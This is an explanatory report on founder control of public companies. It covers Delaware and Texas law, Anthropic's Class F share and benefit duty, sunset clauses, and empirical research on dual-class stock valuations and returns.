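Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, became the first major test of Senate Bill 21 in a fight over founder control. Its co-founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, wanted to change the company's stock so that they could sell billions of dollars' worth and still keep voting control. A special committee approved the plan. The company called it a fair way to keep its leaders engaged, according to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*.

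Laster blocked the plan in October 2026. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that stockholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the committee acted to appease the founders instead of advancing the company's interests. Laster accepted that the committee members were independent and had not been negligent, but found that they might not have acted in the good faith that the statute requires.

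Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*, argues that this reading defeats the purpose of the bill. Delaware precedent defines bad faith as "intentional dereliction of duty", and Tian thinks the evidence, which included the board's use of the messaging app Signal and Prince's temper, falls far short of that. But the statute lists good faith separately from the absence of gross negligence, so a careful, independent committee does not automatically meet the condition. Directors who knowingly served the founders at the company's expense would be acting in bad faith even under the strict definition. Whether the evidence supports the inference that they did so is harder to judge, but an injunction requires only that the stockholders will probably prove it.

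Laster let Cloudflare appeal at once, and by 19 November the company had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan. If the court agrees with Laster, a founder who pressures a committee will risk losing the safe harbour. If it reverses him, an independent committee that follows the right procedure will be much harder to challenge.

Meta has returned to the idea of issuing non-voting shares, which it abandoned when it was called Facebook. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that its investors sued in 2026 over the plan, which they say would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock without giving up control. The court has set a hearing for January.

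Anthropic's founders avoided this kind of lawsuit by securing much the same power before the public bought in.

### SpaceX and Texas law

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so its shareholders cannot rely on Delaware's rules about controllers. Texas has recognised much weaker duties to minority shareholders from the majority than Delaware has. In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to create a general right for minority shareholders to sue for "oppression". They can still bring claims on the company's behalf when directors or officers breach their duties.

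A 2025 Texas law also made those claims harder to win. At a listed company, a plaintiff must overcome the law's presumption that directors and officers acted properly, and must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. A fair-price dispute like the one over Sears Hometown would rarely meet that standard.

The law also lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion of shares. In Delaware, someone who held a single share when the wrong occurred, and still holds it, can bring such a suit, though they usually have to ask the board to act first or show that asking would be futile.

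Shareholders sometimes choose these limits. Jackson (2026), in *What is the solution to corporate imperialism?*, doubts that permissive law caused the rise of powerful founders, because stockholders seem to endorse such founders whenever they can vote. Tesla's stockholders, for example, ratified Musk's pay package and supported the company's move to Texas. But this support is not universal, since most outside votes at Meta in May 2026 favoured equal voting rights.

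### The balancing duty

At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, the directors also owe the balancing duty in section 365 of Delaware's corporation law. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh their doubts about the buyer against the price.

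The duty gives directors wide freedom. A balancing decision satisfies it if the directors are informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve the decision. Owning stock does not by itself make a director interested, so Dario Amodei's $20 billion stake alone would not disqualify him. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when deciding whether directors must pay damages. A successful plaintiff would more likely get an order to stop or reconsider the decision.

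Section 365 binds the board, not the stockholders, so it does not require the founders to consider humanity's interests when they decide how to vote the Class F share. They owe only the duties that a controller owes to the company and its investors.

### Who could enforce Anthropic's purpose

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

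Going public therefore made Anthropic's purpose much easier to enforce, at least on paper. Based on a count of 13.7 billion shares, 2% is 274 million shares, worth $22.7 billion at Anthropic's IPO price of $83. No single founder owns that many. Meeting the $2 million threshold takes only about 24,100 shares, which a hundred investors could reach together with 241 each.

| Possible enforcer | Can it sue over the balance? | What might stop it |
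|---|---|---|
| Large funds | Yes | A win for safety could lower the value of their shares |
| Amazon and Google | Yes, because the test counts shares and not votes | They do business with Anthropic, and Google also competes with it |
| Employees with enough stock | Yes | Their careers and wealth depend on the company |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not alone, because its one share has no economic value | It can replace directors instead |
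| Customers and the public | No | The directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit |

Most investors who can afford such a suit would have more reason to accuse Anthropic of neglecting profits than of neglecting humanity. The duty to balance includes their financial interests, so they could use the same section to challenge an expensive safety decision. The lenient standard would protect the directors in that case, just as it would if they had released a model too early.

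A charity or a wealthy individual who cares about AI safety could buy $2 million of stock in order to sue. They could sell it afterwards, so the main costs would be legal fees and the risk of a fall in the share price. But they would have to show that the board's decision was uninformed, conflicted or beyond what any sensible person would approve. That is hard when the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, as experts told the Associated Press. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when providing the public benefit becomes costly.

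A lawsuit might succeed if the board released a dangerous model without reading its safety reports, or if the directors who approved the release had a personal stake in it that other shareholders did not share. If informed directors had weighed the danger and misjudged it, a court would almost certainly defer to them. The trust could still replace the four directors it elects without proving anything to a judge. That makes the trustees the most practical enforcers of Anthropic's purpose, provided they notice the problem in time and are willing to act.

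## How founder control ends

A founder with enough votes can keep control for life unless the charter says otherwise. A sunset is a charter provision that ends unequal voting on a set date or after a set event. If Tern's charter turned the founders' ten-vote shares into one-vote shares after seven years, their share of the vote would fall at once from 52.6% to 10%, though they would own as much of the company as before.

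### Dates, events and shareholdings

The simplest sunset clause ends founder control on a fixed date. Groupon, the discount-coupon company, listed in 2011 with a charter that required its share classes to merge after five years, and they merged in 2016. A fixed date guards against a founder whose judgment has declined or whose knowledge of the market is out of date, without anyone having to prove either. But it also removes control from a founder who is still the best person for the job. The date may fall two years before an expensive project pays off, and a hostile bidder can read it in the charter and wait. A founder about to lose control also has a reason to use it first, for instance by selling the company on terms that suit the founder.

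Other sunsets depend on an event in the founder's life or career. If extra votes end at death, heirs cannot inherit control of a company they may know nothing about, but the company loses its leader and its protection from a takeover at about the same time. If extra votes end when the founder leaves, the founder cannot control the company from retirement, but one who wants to keep control has a reason never to retire. Lawyers can also argue about what counts as leaving, since many founders step down as chief executive and stay on as chair.

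A sunset clause triggered by a founder's dismissal lets the board end the founder's control. It is nearly useless if the founder elects the board, because the founder can replace the directors before they act. It is more useful at a company like Anthropic, where someone else elects most of the directors.

The last kind ends a founder's control when their stake falls below a minimum, which limits the gap between votes and ownership. Bumble's charter combines such a minimum with an end date. A minimum discourages founders from giving stock to charity and from issuing new shares for an acquisition that would help everyone. It can also be too low to matter, as Palantir's may become if the company keeps issuing stock.

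### The argument against perpetual control

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case for sunsets in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They were willing to assume that founder control can be good for investors at the IPO. Their argument is about what happens later:

1. The benefits tend to shrink. A founder's special skill or vision matters most early on, and over decades the business changes and the founder ages.
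2. The costs tend to grow. Founders usually sell stock over time while keeping their votes, so they bear less and less of the loss from a bad decision.
3. A founder will often keep control after it has stopped being worth having, because giving it up costs the founder everything and most of the gain goes to other people.
4. Other shareholders cannot outvote the founder, so they cannot end the arrangement themselves.

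They concluded that the charter adopted at the IPO should set an end date for the founder's control, and that only a vote of shareholders unconnected to the founder should be able to extend it.

To illustrate the third step, suppose that giving all shares equal votes would raise Tern's value from $5 billion to $5.5 billion. The founders own a tenth of the company, so they would gain $50 million. If control is worth $100 million to them in pay, status and freedom, they will refuse, and the other shareholders will miss out on $450 million. Those shareholders could in theory pay the founders to agree, but there are thousands of them, scattered, and they would struggle to organise the payment.

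That step assumes only ordinary self-interest, so it is hard to dispute. The first step is much easier to dispute, and studies of how dual-class companies' value changes as they age mainly address that one. Bebchuk and Kastiel's leading example was Sumner Redstone, who still controlled Viacom and CBS in his nineties while lawyers argued in court over his mental capacity. They also pointed out that Snap's founders, then in their twenties, could stay in control for half a century.

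Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon replied in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that fixed dates are arbitrary, since companies mature at different speeds and no evidence shows that seven years is better than five or fifteen. They added that an approaching deadline can distort a founder's decisions. They preferred sunsets that take effect when the reason for the control ends, such as when the founder no longer has a role in the company.

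An extension vote only partly answers this objection. The date then decides only when shareholders get to choose, but a founder who must win a vote in year seven has to please investors in year six, and the extra votes were meant to free the founder from that kind of pressure. A sunset tied to departure, however, would do nothing about a founder who stays at work, keeps plenty of stock and has become bad at the job. Bebchuk and Kastiel worried about this case most, and only a sunset tied to a date reliably addresses it.

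The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other large investors, supports one share, one vote, and favours a fixed end date where companies have unequal votes. In 2018 it asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require any newly listed company with unequal votes to end them within seven years, unless the holders of each class of shares, voting separately, approved an extension. Neither exchange adopted the rule. At Anthropic, a seven-year limit would end the founders' extra votes in November 2033.

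### The terms at five companies

| Company | What ends or breaks the founders' control | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg's stake falls below about 9.1%, so his ten-vote shares no longer carry a majority | His departure from the company |
| Snap | A founder's ten-vote shares convert nine months after his death, or if he holds too few of them | A founder's departure from the company |
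| Palantir | The founders together hold fewer than 100 million shares | New shares that dilute the founders |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk no longer has most of the votes in the ten-vote class, which elects a majority of the board | New one-vote shares sold to the public |
| Anthropic | The Founder LLC has fewer than three members for 90 days | New shares, or gifts of up to 98% of each founder's stock |

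In 2016, Meta proposed a stricter rule as part of a plan to issue non-voting shares. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares would have converted if he gave up his leadership role, to prevent him from controlling the company after he stopped running it. Meta later dropped the plan, so the rule never took effect.

Meta's and SpaceX's founders can lose control by giving up stock, and Palantir's founders can lose it by giving up too much of their stock. At Anthropic, control depends far more on the number of people than on the number of shares, so the rules on who belongs to the Founder LLC determine how long control lasts.

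### How a founder loses a place

A member of the LLC can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to the September Reuters story that Ya Libnan ran. Quitting presumably means leaving their job at Anthropic.

According to Lichtenberg, founders must keep only 2% of their shares. At the IPO price, each founder's 2% is worth about $400 million, or about 0.035% of the company.

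A majority of the "continuing founders", as Popular AI calls them, directs the Class F share, so the number needed starts at four and falls as founders leave. The table assumes equal stakes and 13.7 billion shares in total.

| Members left | Members needed to direct Class F | Their combined stake now | Their stake if each gives away 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 6.9% | 0.14% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.9% | 0.14% |
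| 5 | 3 | 5.2% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 3 | 5.2% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 2 | 3.4% | 0.07% |
| 2 or fewer | Class F ends after 90 days | | |

If the LLC had the minimum number of members, two people could cast 50.1% of the votes in a company worth $1.5 trillion. With an even number of members, a tie is possible even if nobody abstains, and the LLC would then have to divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders.

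### Who can take a founder's place

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven founders "will initially be the sole members" of the LLC, but Dina reports that the filing lets each of them name successors in a confidential, ranked list. Ranking makes sense because a first choice may have died or may not want the job. The secrecy is harder to defend, because someone buying Anthropic stock cannot find out who might one day help direct a majority of the votes, while anyone can look up the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

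The accounts differ on whether these successors count toward keeping Class F in force. According to Lichtenberg, Class F ends if the number of original founders in the LLC stays below three for 90 days. Reuters, working from an earlier copy of the prospectus, reported that the sunset begins when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain, followed by a transition period, which may be the same 90 days. The Reuters version seems more likely to be complete, because there would be little reason to name successors in advance if they did not count. Lichtenberg may have left them out for brevity.

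If they do count, founder control can outlast all seven founders. If successors can't name their own successors, Class F ends at the latest when too few of the people on the founders' lists are left. If they can, Class F could continue indefinitely, and the LLC would come to resemble the trust, a small body that picks its own members. The trustees may not own stock in the company, though, while these accounts mention no rule against a successor being an executive, a relative or a large shareholder.

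Fisch and Solomon's kind of sunset would rule this out, because it ends control when the founder's personal contribution ends.

The founders might also try to change the sunset. The board must propose any charter amendment, so the founders would need the support of at least one of the trust's four directors. Class F could then pass the amendment in the general vote. Class A shareholders might not get a separate vote, because the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in a 2024 case involving Fox and Snap that a class votes separately only on changes to rights specific to that class. Class A shareholders could still sue, since the founders would be using their votes to change the status quo in their own favour. Nasdaq might also treat a longer life for Class F as a reduction in public shareholders' votes.

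### Four founders leave to start a rival

The seven founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic, so a second split is easy to imagine. If four of them quit to found a competitor and nobody replaces them in the LLC, the three remaining members are just enough for Class F to survive. Any two of the three can direct it, and the company's public shareholders are no closer to a majority than before.

The four who left would keep their Class A shares, about 7% of the company, and could vote them against the three who remained. They would lose any general vote on which two of those three agreed.

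But each of the last three members would have more bargaining power than any of the original seven had, because if one of them left, the group would fall below the minimum of three and the 90 days would begin. Each could therefore demand a lot in return for staying, such as a bigger budget for their own team or a veto over a decision the other two would otherwise make.

The result would be different if each departing founder's first-choice successor took the empty place. The LLC would again have seven members, and the four newcomers would be a majority. People chosen by the owners of a rival company could then direct the controlling share of Anthropic. A carefully written agreement would cancel the successor list of any founder who quits to compete, or let the remaining members reject the names on it. Without such a term, a founder who defected would be replaced in the same way as one who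 died, although the remaining members would have reason to distrust only the defector's successor.

If five founders left without successors, the 90-day period would start immediately. Filling just one of their places before it ended would presumably stop the countdown.

### The others expel a founder

American contracts usually define "cause" as serious misconduct, such as fraud, a crime or a deliberate breach of duty. A disagreement about how fast to release a model would not normally qualify. Reuters does not report who decides whether there is cause, which is as important as the definition.

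If the other members decide expulsions by majority, four founders could expel another founder, leaving six, and still have enough votes to direct Class F. They could do this twice more, until only the four were left. They would gain little voting power, because four already decide everything, but they would remove colleagues who might later win one of them over. The sunset limits such expulsions, since a group that expels too many people loses Class F altogether.

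The expelled founder would keep their shares and could go to court. If the LLC is a Delaware company, its agreement can remove the members' duties of loyalty to each other, but not the implied promise to apply the agreement in good faith. A judge could therefore ask whether the others had invented the misconduct. If the expelled founder's chosen successor then joined the LLC, the successor might also oppose the four.

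The result would be different if Anthropic's board decided, because the trust's directors have a majority on the board and the trust could gradually reduce the founders' group. To end Class F, the trust would need to find cause against five of the seven founders, which is implausible unless they shared in the misconduct. But if it removed even one, Class A shareholders would decide the next time the other six split evenly.

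The reported list does not cover dismissal without cause. If the trust's directors fired Dario Amodei because they disagreed with his strategy, he would not have quit or been accused of misconduct. Read literally, the terms would let him stay in the LLC and help vote the Class F share against the directors who fired him. Under the opposite rule, the board could end the founders' control by dismissing five employees. The literal reading seems more likely, since founders who wanted protection from outsiders would be unlikely to give them such an easy way to remove it.

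### The day after Class F ends

Nobody would lose a board seat on the first day after founder control ended. The directors elected by the founders would serve out their terms, and the trust's four directors would still be a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust would control the board, but the trustees still could not manage the company themselves. The trust's control of its fourth seat is less certain than its control of the others because, according to Zinner, filling that seat requires an additional approval.

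Class A shareholders would cast the entire general vote instead of 49.9% of it. Amazon and Google, which according to Zinner owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, would gain no votes because their Class N shares carry none in the general vote. With those shares excluded, the seven founders' present holdings would carry about 17% of the vote, or about 3% if they had given 80% of their stock to independent charities.

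Class A shareholders could then elect three directors, though perhaps not all at once. After Class F ends, the board divides into three groups of similar size, each with a three-year term, according to KSL. With seven seats, the groups would probably have two, two and three directors. If each group included one Class A seat, those shareholders could replace only one director a year. Companies once widely used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped it. Anthropic's founders don't need a staggered board while they hold Class F, which explains why it begins only afterwards.

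Staggering could also slow down the trust, because directors on a staggered board normally can't be removed without cause. Unless Anthropic's charter preserves the trust's power to remove its own directors without cause, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one.

Even if a bidder bought every Class A share, the trust's directors would still have four of the board's seven votes. A merger would need the approval of both those directors and the shareholders.

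Without Class F to block them, investors might also be able to end the trust by themselves, provided that the 85% rule still exists and nearly all of them agree. Class A shareholders would then elect the whole board, but because directors' terms are staggered, they would still need two annual meetings to replace a majority of it.

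## Control with little money at stake

Founders who control a company can make choices whose costs fall mainly on other shareholders. The less of the company they own, the more tempting such choices become. Economists who object to a wide gap between votes and ownership argue that founders with small stakes lose too little from their bad decisions. Defenders reply that founders want control to carry out plans investors cannot yet judge. Researchers have studied share prices for about two decades to see which side is right, with mixed results.

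### When a bad decision pays

Suppose a founder controls a company and owns a fraction *a* of it. A decision would lower the total value of the shares by *L* and give the founder a private benefit, *B*, that no other shareholder gets. The benefit might be money, such as an inflated salary, or something the founder would pay to have, such as fame. The founder bears only *aL* of the loss and so comes out ahead whenever:

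*B* > *aL*

If *L* is also larger than *B*, the decision is wasteful, because it destroys more value than the founder gains. The middle column of the table shows the founder's share of a $1 billion loss, which is the smallest private benefit that would make the decision worthwhile for the founder. The last column shows the largest loss, *B*/*a*, that a founder would accept for a private benefit of $100 million.

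| Founder's stake | Founder's part of a $1 billion loss | Largest loss accepted for a $100 million benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 2% | $20 million | $5 billion |

The loss a founder would accept, shown in the last column, grows faster and faster as the stake shrinks. Going from 50% to 10% adds $800 million to that loss, while going from 10% to 2% adds $4 billion. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, identified two reasons for this. A smaller stake makes a larger number of wasteful decisions attractive to the founder, and the added decisions are the most wasteful ones.

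They worked through a controller's choice between two projects, X and Y. Let *V* be a project's whole value, including the controller's private benefit. The controller keeps that benefit and gets a fraction *a* of the rest. Project Y is worth more in total, but X has the larger private benefit. The controller will still choose X if:

*V*<sub>Y</sub> − *V*<sub>X</sub> < ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × (*B*<sub>X</sub> − *B*<sub>Y</sub>)

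Suppose X gives the controller an extra private benefit equal to 3% of X's value. A controller who owns half the company chooses X over Y only if Y is less than 3% more valuable. With a 10% stake, that threshold rises to 27%. With a 2% stake, it rises to 147%, so the controller would choose X unless Y were about two and a half times as valuable.

### Small-minority controllers

Most companies have some protection against this problem. If a company has no dominant shareholder, its managers may own very little of it, but shareholders or a takeover bidder can replace them. Nobody can replace a majority owner, but that owner bears most of the loss from a bad decision. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) point out in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that a founder with a small stake and a secure majority of the votes can't be replaced either, and bears only a small part of the loss.

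Their list of tempting choices includes more than taking money from the company. A founder might stay on as chief executive too long, send a promising opportunity to another business, buy companies in order to run a larger one, or refuse a good takeover offer. The founder might also pick a less profitable strategy because it improves their reputation or moves the world in a direction they favour. This last motive counts as a private benefit even if the founder's cause is a good one, because the inequality compares the founder's gain only with the shareholders' loss.

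Bebchuk and Kastiel call a controller with less than 15% of a company a small-minority controller, and one with less than 5% a tiny-minority controller. They read the charters of American dual-class companies to find the smallest stake each controller could hold without losing control. That stake was below 15% in more than 90% of cases and below 5% in more than 30%. Snap's two founders each owned about 18% at the IPO, but by this calculation they could have kept control with 1.4% each.

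If a decision cost all Anthropic shareholders $1 billion, the founders would together lose about $120 million now, but only $24 million after they had given away 80% of their stock. Directing the Class F share takes four founders, who would together lose about $69 million now or $14 million after the gifts.

These calculations overstate the danger in two ways. The founders may still care about the value of shares they have given to charity, in which case their interest in the company's value falls by less than their legal stake. Their votes also do not give them control of the board.

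A small percentage of a very large company can also be a lot of money. After their gifts, the founders would still have $27 billion of stock at the IPO price, so a decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost them $2.7 billion. Few private benefits are worth that much. The inequality is therefore more worrying for decisions that cost a small fraction of the company's value than for decisions that could ruin it.

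### Law and reputation as limits

The argument depends on founders being able to get large private benefits. Courts prevent some of these by scrutinizing self-dealing, but the law does much less to limit most of the other choices on Bebchuk and Kastiel's list.

Delaware also weakened that scrutiny in 2025. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) predict in *Controllers Unbound* that controllers will extract larger private benefits as a result, and that public investors will lose more than controllers gain. Their forecast is based on theory because the change is so recent.

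Reputation is another limit on founders, though a weaker one if they never expect to raise money again by selling shares. Bebchuk and colleagues cite evidence from South Africa that controllers with better reputations tended to keep smaller stakes, presumably because investors trusted them even when they had less of their own money at risk. They also describe the Russian firm Menatep, which faced accusations of stripping profits from the subsidiaries of its oil company, Yukos. When Menatep bought another oil company, the shares of that company's subsidiary fell sharply.

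### Plans that investors cannot judge

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Goshen and Hamdani think this account is wrong about why most founders want control. A founder may sincerely expect a plan to earn more than the market but be unable to prove it. They call the value the founder sees in such a plan "idiosyncratic vision". Unlike a private benefit, this value is shared by all shareholders in proportion to their holdings if the plan works.

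Investors have their own reason to want control. When a company does badly, they often cannot tell whether the founder is lazy, incompetent or unlucky, or whether the company just needs more time to succeed. The right to dismiss the founder protects them from laziness and incompetence, but they may also use it when the founder is only unlucky or needs more time.

Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford as an example. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to start selling cars, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they shut the company down. At his second company, investors replaced him with Henry Leland, renamed the company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the most successful businesses in history. The story helps explain why Ford valued control, but it is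 weaker evidence that investors were wrong to deny it to him, because Cadillac succeeded too.

The same disagreement could arise at Tern without anyone behaving badly. Suppose the founders want to spend $500 million on a product that would add $2 billion to the company's value, after costs, if it succeeded, and lose the full $500 million if it failed. The project is worth trying if its chance of success is above 20%. The founders think the chance is 40%, which makes the expected gain $500 million. Investors think it is 10%, which makes the expected loss $250 million.

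If the founders want only to make the company more valuable, the size of their stake does not affect their choice. They expect to gain from the project whether they own 2% of Tern or half of it. The stake matters if they also want the fame of launching the product. Suppose they privately agree with the investors that the chance is 10%. Their part of the expected loss is $25 million if they own 10% of Tern, but only $5 million if they own 2%, which a fairly mild desire for fame could outweigh. Outsiders see the same decision whichever motive is behind it, so they have to guess.

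Critics must therefore assume that private benefits are large, that law and reputation do not prevent many of them, and that founders' better judgment does not make up for the harm. Defenders must assume that most founders are sincere and that, when investors disagree with them, founders are right often enough to justify the failures. They must also assume that investors would otherwise interfere, since a founder whom investors already trust gains little from extra votes.

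Goshen and Hamdani's argument is also strongest in the case they mainly analyse, where the founder owns a large part of the company and so backs the plan with their own money. The argument explains why a founder might need a majority of the votes, but it gives much less reason to let the founder keep those votes after selling nearly all their stock.

Another defence is that a wide gap between votes and ownership can make a founder easier to replace. Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) considered a founder who knows more about the company than a better-qualified buyer. If control comes with a large block of valuable shares, the founder can use that knowledge to hold out for a high price, and the deal may fail. The two sides have less to haggle over when the block is small. This works only if the buyer can acquire the votes, which automatic conversion often prevents.

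### Price and return are different tests

Researchers usually measure either how highly the stock market values a company or how much its shares return over time. A structure that harms shareholders can lower the company's valuation without lowering the return.

Suppose again that investors pay $50 for a Tern share with equal votes but only $48 under founder control, and that three years later the share is worth $60 in the first case and $57.60 in the second. They earn 20% either way, even though founder control has made the company 4% less valuable.

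Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter's *What's in a vote?* (2008) found roughly this pattern in 2,622 American IPOs from 1990 to 1998, of which 253 were dual-class. Dual-class companies had lower share prices relative to their earnings than other companies, both at the IPO and for at least the next five years. But their later share returns were not abnormally low. When 37 of the dual-class companies gave all their shares equal votes, their share prices rose 5% to 6% more than expected.

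The law scholar Bobby Reddy reviewed many such studies on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) and reached a more favourable conclusion. On average, dual-class companies had lower valuations but better operating results than similar companies, and their investors earned at least equal returns. That could mean these companies are undervalued, or that investors demand a higher return for the risk that a controller will mistreat them.

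### Do companies lose value when the wedge grows?

In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held, on average, about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. In the paper's regressions, Tobin's *q* (roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets) rose with insiders' share of the economic rights and fell with their share of the votes.

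This fits the inequality, but insiders' holdings might result from a company's value rather than cause it. Gompers and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting dual-class status from facts that should not affect value directly, such as whether a company bears a person's name. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, by the finance professors Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, questions this method because a person's name suggests that a founding family is involved, which may itself affect value. With the Gompers correction, the harmful effect of votes almost disappeared, while the benefit of a larger stake mostly remained. The Gompers study is therefore better evidence that founders should own a lot of stock than that extra votes are harmful in themselves.

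Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) asked how the damage happens. They used the same list to study 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003, dividing insiders' percentage of the votes by their percentage of the economic rights. As this ratio rose:

- an extra dollar of cash in the company was worth less to outside shareholders
- chief executives were paid more
- share prices reacted worse to acquisitions, and companies were less likely to abandon the unpopular ones
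- large capital investments added less to shareholder value

These are some of the specific harms that the theory predicts, which makes the study more persuasive than a simple comparison of prices. But Masulis and colleagues did not try to separate cause from correlation, because they thought no credible method was available. Their ratio rises when insiders gain votes and when they sell stock, so it cannot show which of the two causes the harm.

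### Value over a company's life

The effect appears to change as companies age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) studied 695 American companies that went public with two classes of stock between 1980 and 2019. They paired 563 of them with single-class companies from the same industry that had similar assets and profits and listed at about the same time. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for their single-class matches, a premium of about 14%. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount from the seventh year on.

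The early premium came entirely from companies whose founder held a top job and was younger than 49, the median age. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the wedge had widened. Over eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the average wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. These results fit Goshen and Hamdani's theory well in the early years and the small-stake argument in the later ones.

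Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern in 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. They also found that shares in young companies rose about 3.5% more than expected when the company announced it would adopt unequal votes, while shares in mature companies fell. When mature companies announced a return to equal votes, their shares rose by 4.4%, but the same news had no effect on shares in young companies. Investors seemed to value founder control while a company was young and to welcome its end once the company had matured.

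In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared dual-class companies whose charters allowed permanent control with those whose charters ended it through a sunset clause. He reported that, seven or more years after the IPO, companies with permanent control traded at a significant discount to those with sunsets. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite this as support for sunsets. But founders who agree to an end date may differ from those who refuse one, perhaps because they are more confident of keeping investors' support without extra votes.

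### Returns since 1980

Ritter's figures for 9,253 American IPOs from 1980 to 2024 look much better for dual-class companies. He measures each stock's return from the close of its first trading day over the next three years, or to the end of 2025 for the newest listings, and compares it with the return on an established company with a similar market value and price-to-book ratio.

| Type of company | Number of IPOs | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies |
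|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

The gap in returns between dual-class and single-class companies is 21 points in technology and less than two points elsewhere. If unequal votes alone raised returns that much, the gap should be larger outside technology too. The gap in technology is more likely due to something about the particular technology companies that listed with dual-class shares.

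The dates of the IPOs are part of the explanation. About 93% of the single-class technology companies went public before 2015, but only 52% of the dual-class ones did. The single-class group includes nearly 600 companies that listed in 1999 and 2000, just before or during the collapse of the internet bubble. Ritter's comparison companies were traded over the same years, but he did not match them by industry, so they would not have fallen as far.

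High returns can also compensate investors for risk. Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies, from 2001 to 2017. Founding families held the super-voting shares at 89% of its dual-class companies. Ordinary shareholders in those companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without a controlling family. Anderson and colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk that the family will exploit ordinary shareholders. Shareholders would also have earned an extra return if investors had underestimated a founder's unusual skill.

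### Whether founders stay too long

Founders with voting control may be tempted to stay on as chief executive after they stop being the best choice, and recent studies have tested this. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) followed 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020, and matched each with two single-class companies. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the IPO at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class companies.

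Acquisitions explained the whole difference, because Aran and colleagues counted a sale as the end of the chief executive's tenure, and buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. Boards replaced chief executives at about the same rate in both groups, and poor performance explained a similar proportion of departures. Adams and Ferreira's own study of 3,290 IPOs from 2000 to 2025 also found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at dual-class companies.

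This weakens the claim that founders use their votes mainly to keep their jobs. They may still block good takeover offers, which would explain the lower rate of acquisitions. A founder can also step down as chief executive and keep voting control, so a normal rate of chief executive turnover may be weak evidence of who controls the company.

### Why the results conflict

Founders choose voting structures and bargain over them with investors, so the structures are not randomly assigned. The founders of the most promising companies can ask for the most. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found that founder control became more common in industries where private funding was plentiful, which gave founders an alternative to accepting investors' terms. A company in high demand may therefore get both a high price and a dual-class charter, without either causing the other. This selection can also create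 bias in the opposite direction, if founders who plan to enjoy large private benefits especially want extra votes.

Family businesses and media companies dominated the dual-class group in the period Gompers and colleagues studied, whereas founder-led technology companies dominate the recent listings. In many older cases, another company held control. Field and Lowry (2022) found that only about a third of dual-class IPOs from 1988 to 2017 were founder firms, and that in about 22% a parent company kept the high-vote shares of a business it was spinning off.

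Belgium provided a better test in the 1930s, when change was imposed on every company at once. Its stock exchange began printing one asterisk beside the name of each company that had had unequal votes since its creation and two beside each that had adopted them later. In 1934 parliament abolished unequal votes. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found that shares in the late adopters fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose when unequal votes were abolished. Shares in the early adopters did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly on the abolition. This supports the view that unequal votes do less harm when a company has them from the start. But all the companies received the news at the same time, so anything else that moved the market then could distort the result.

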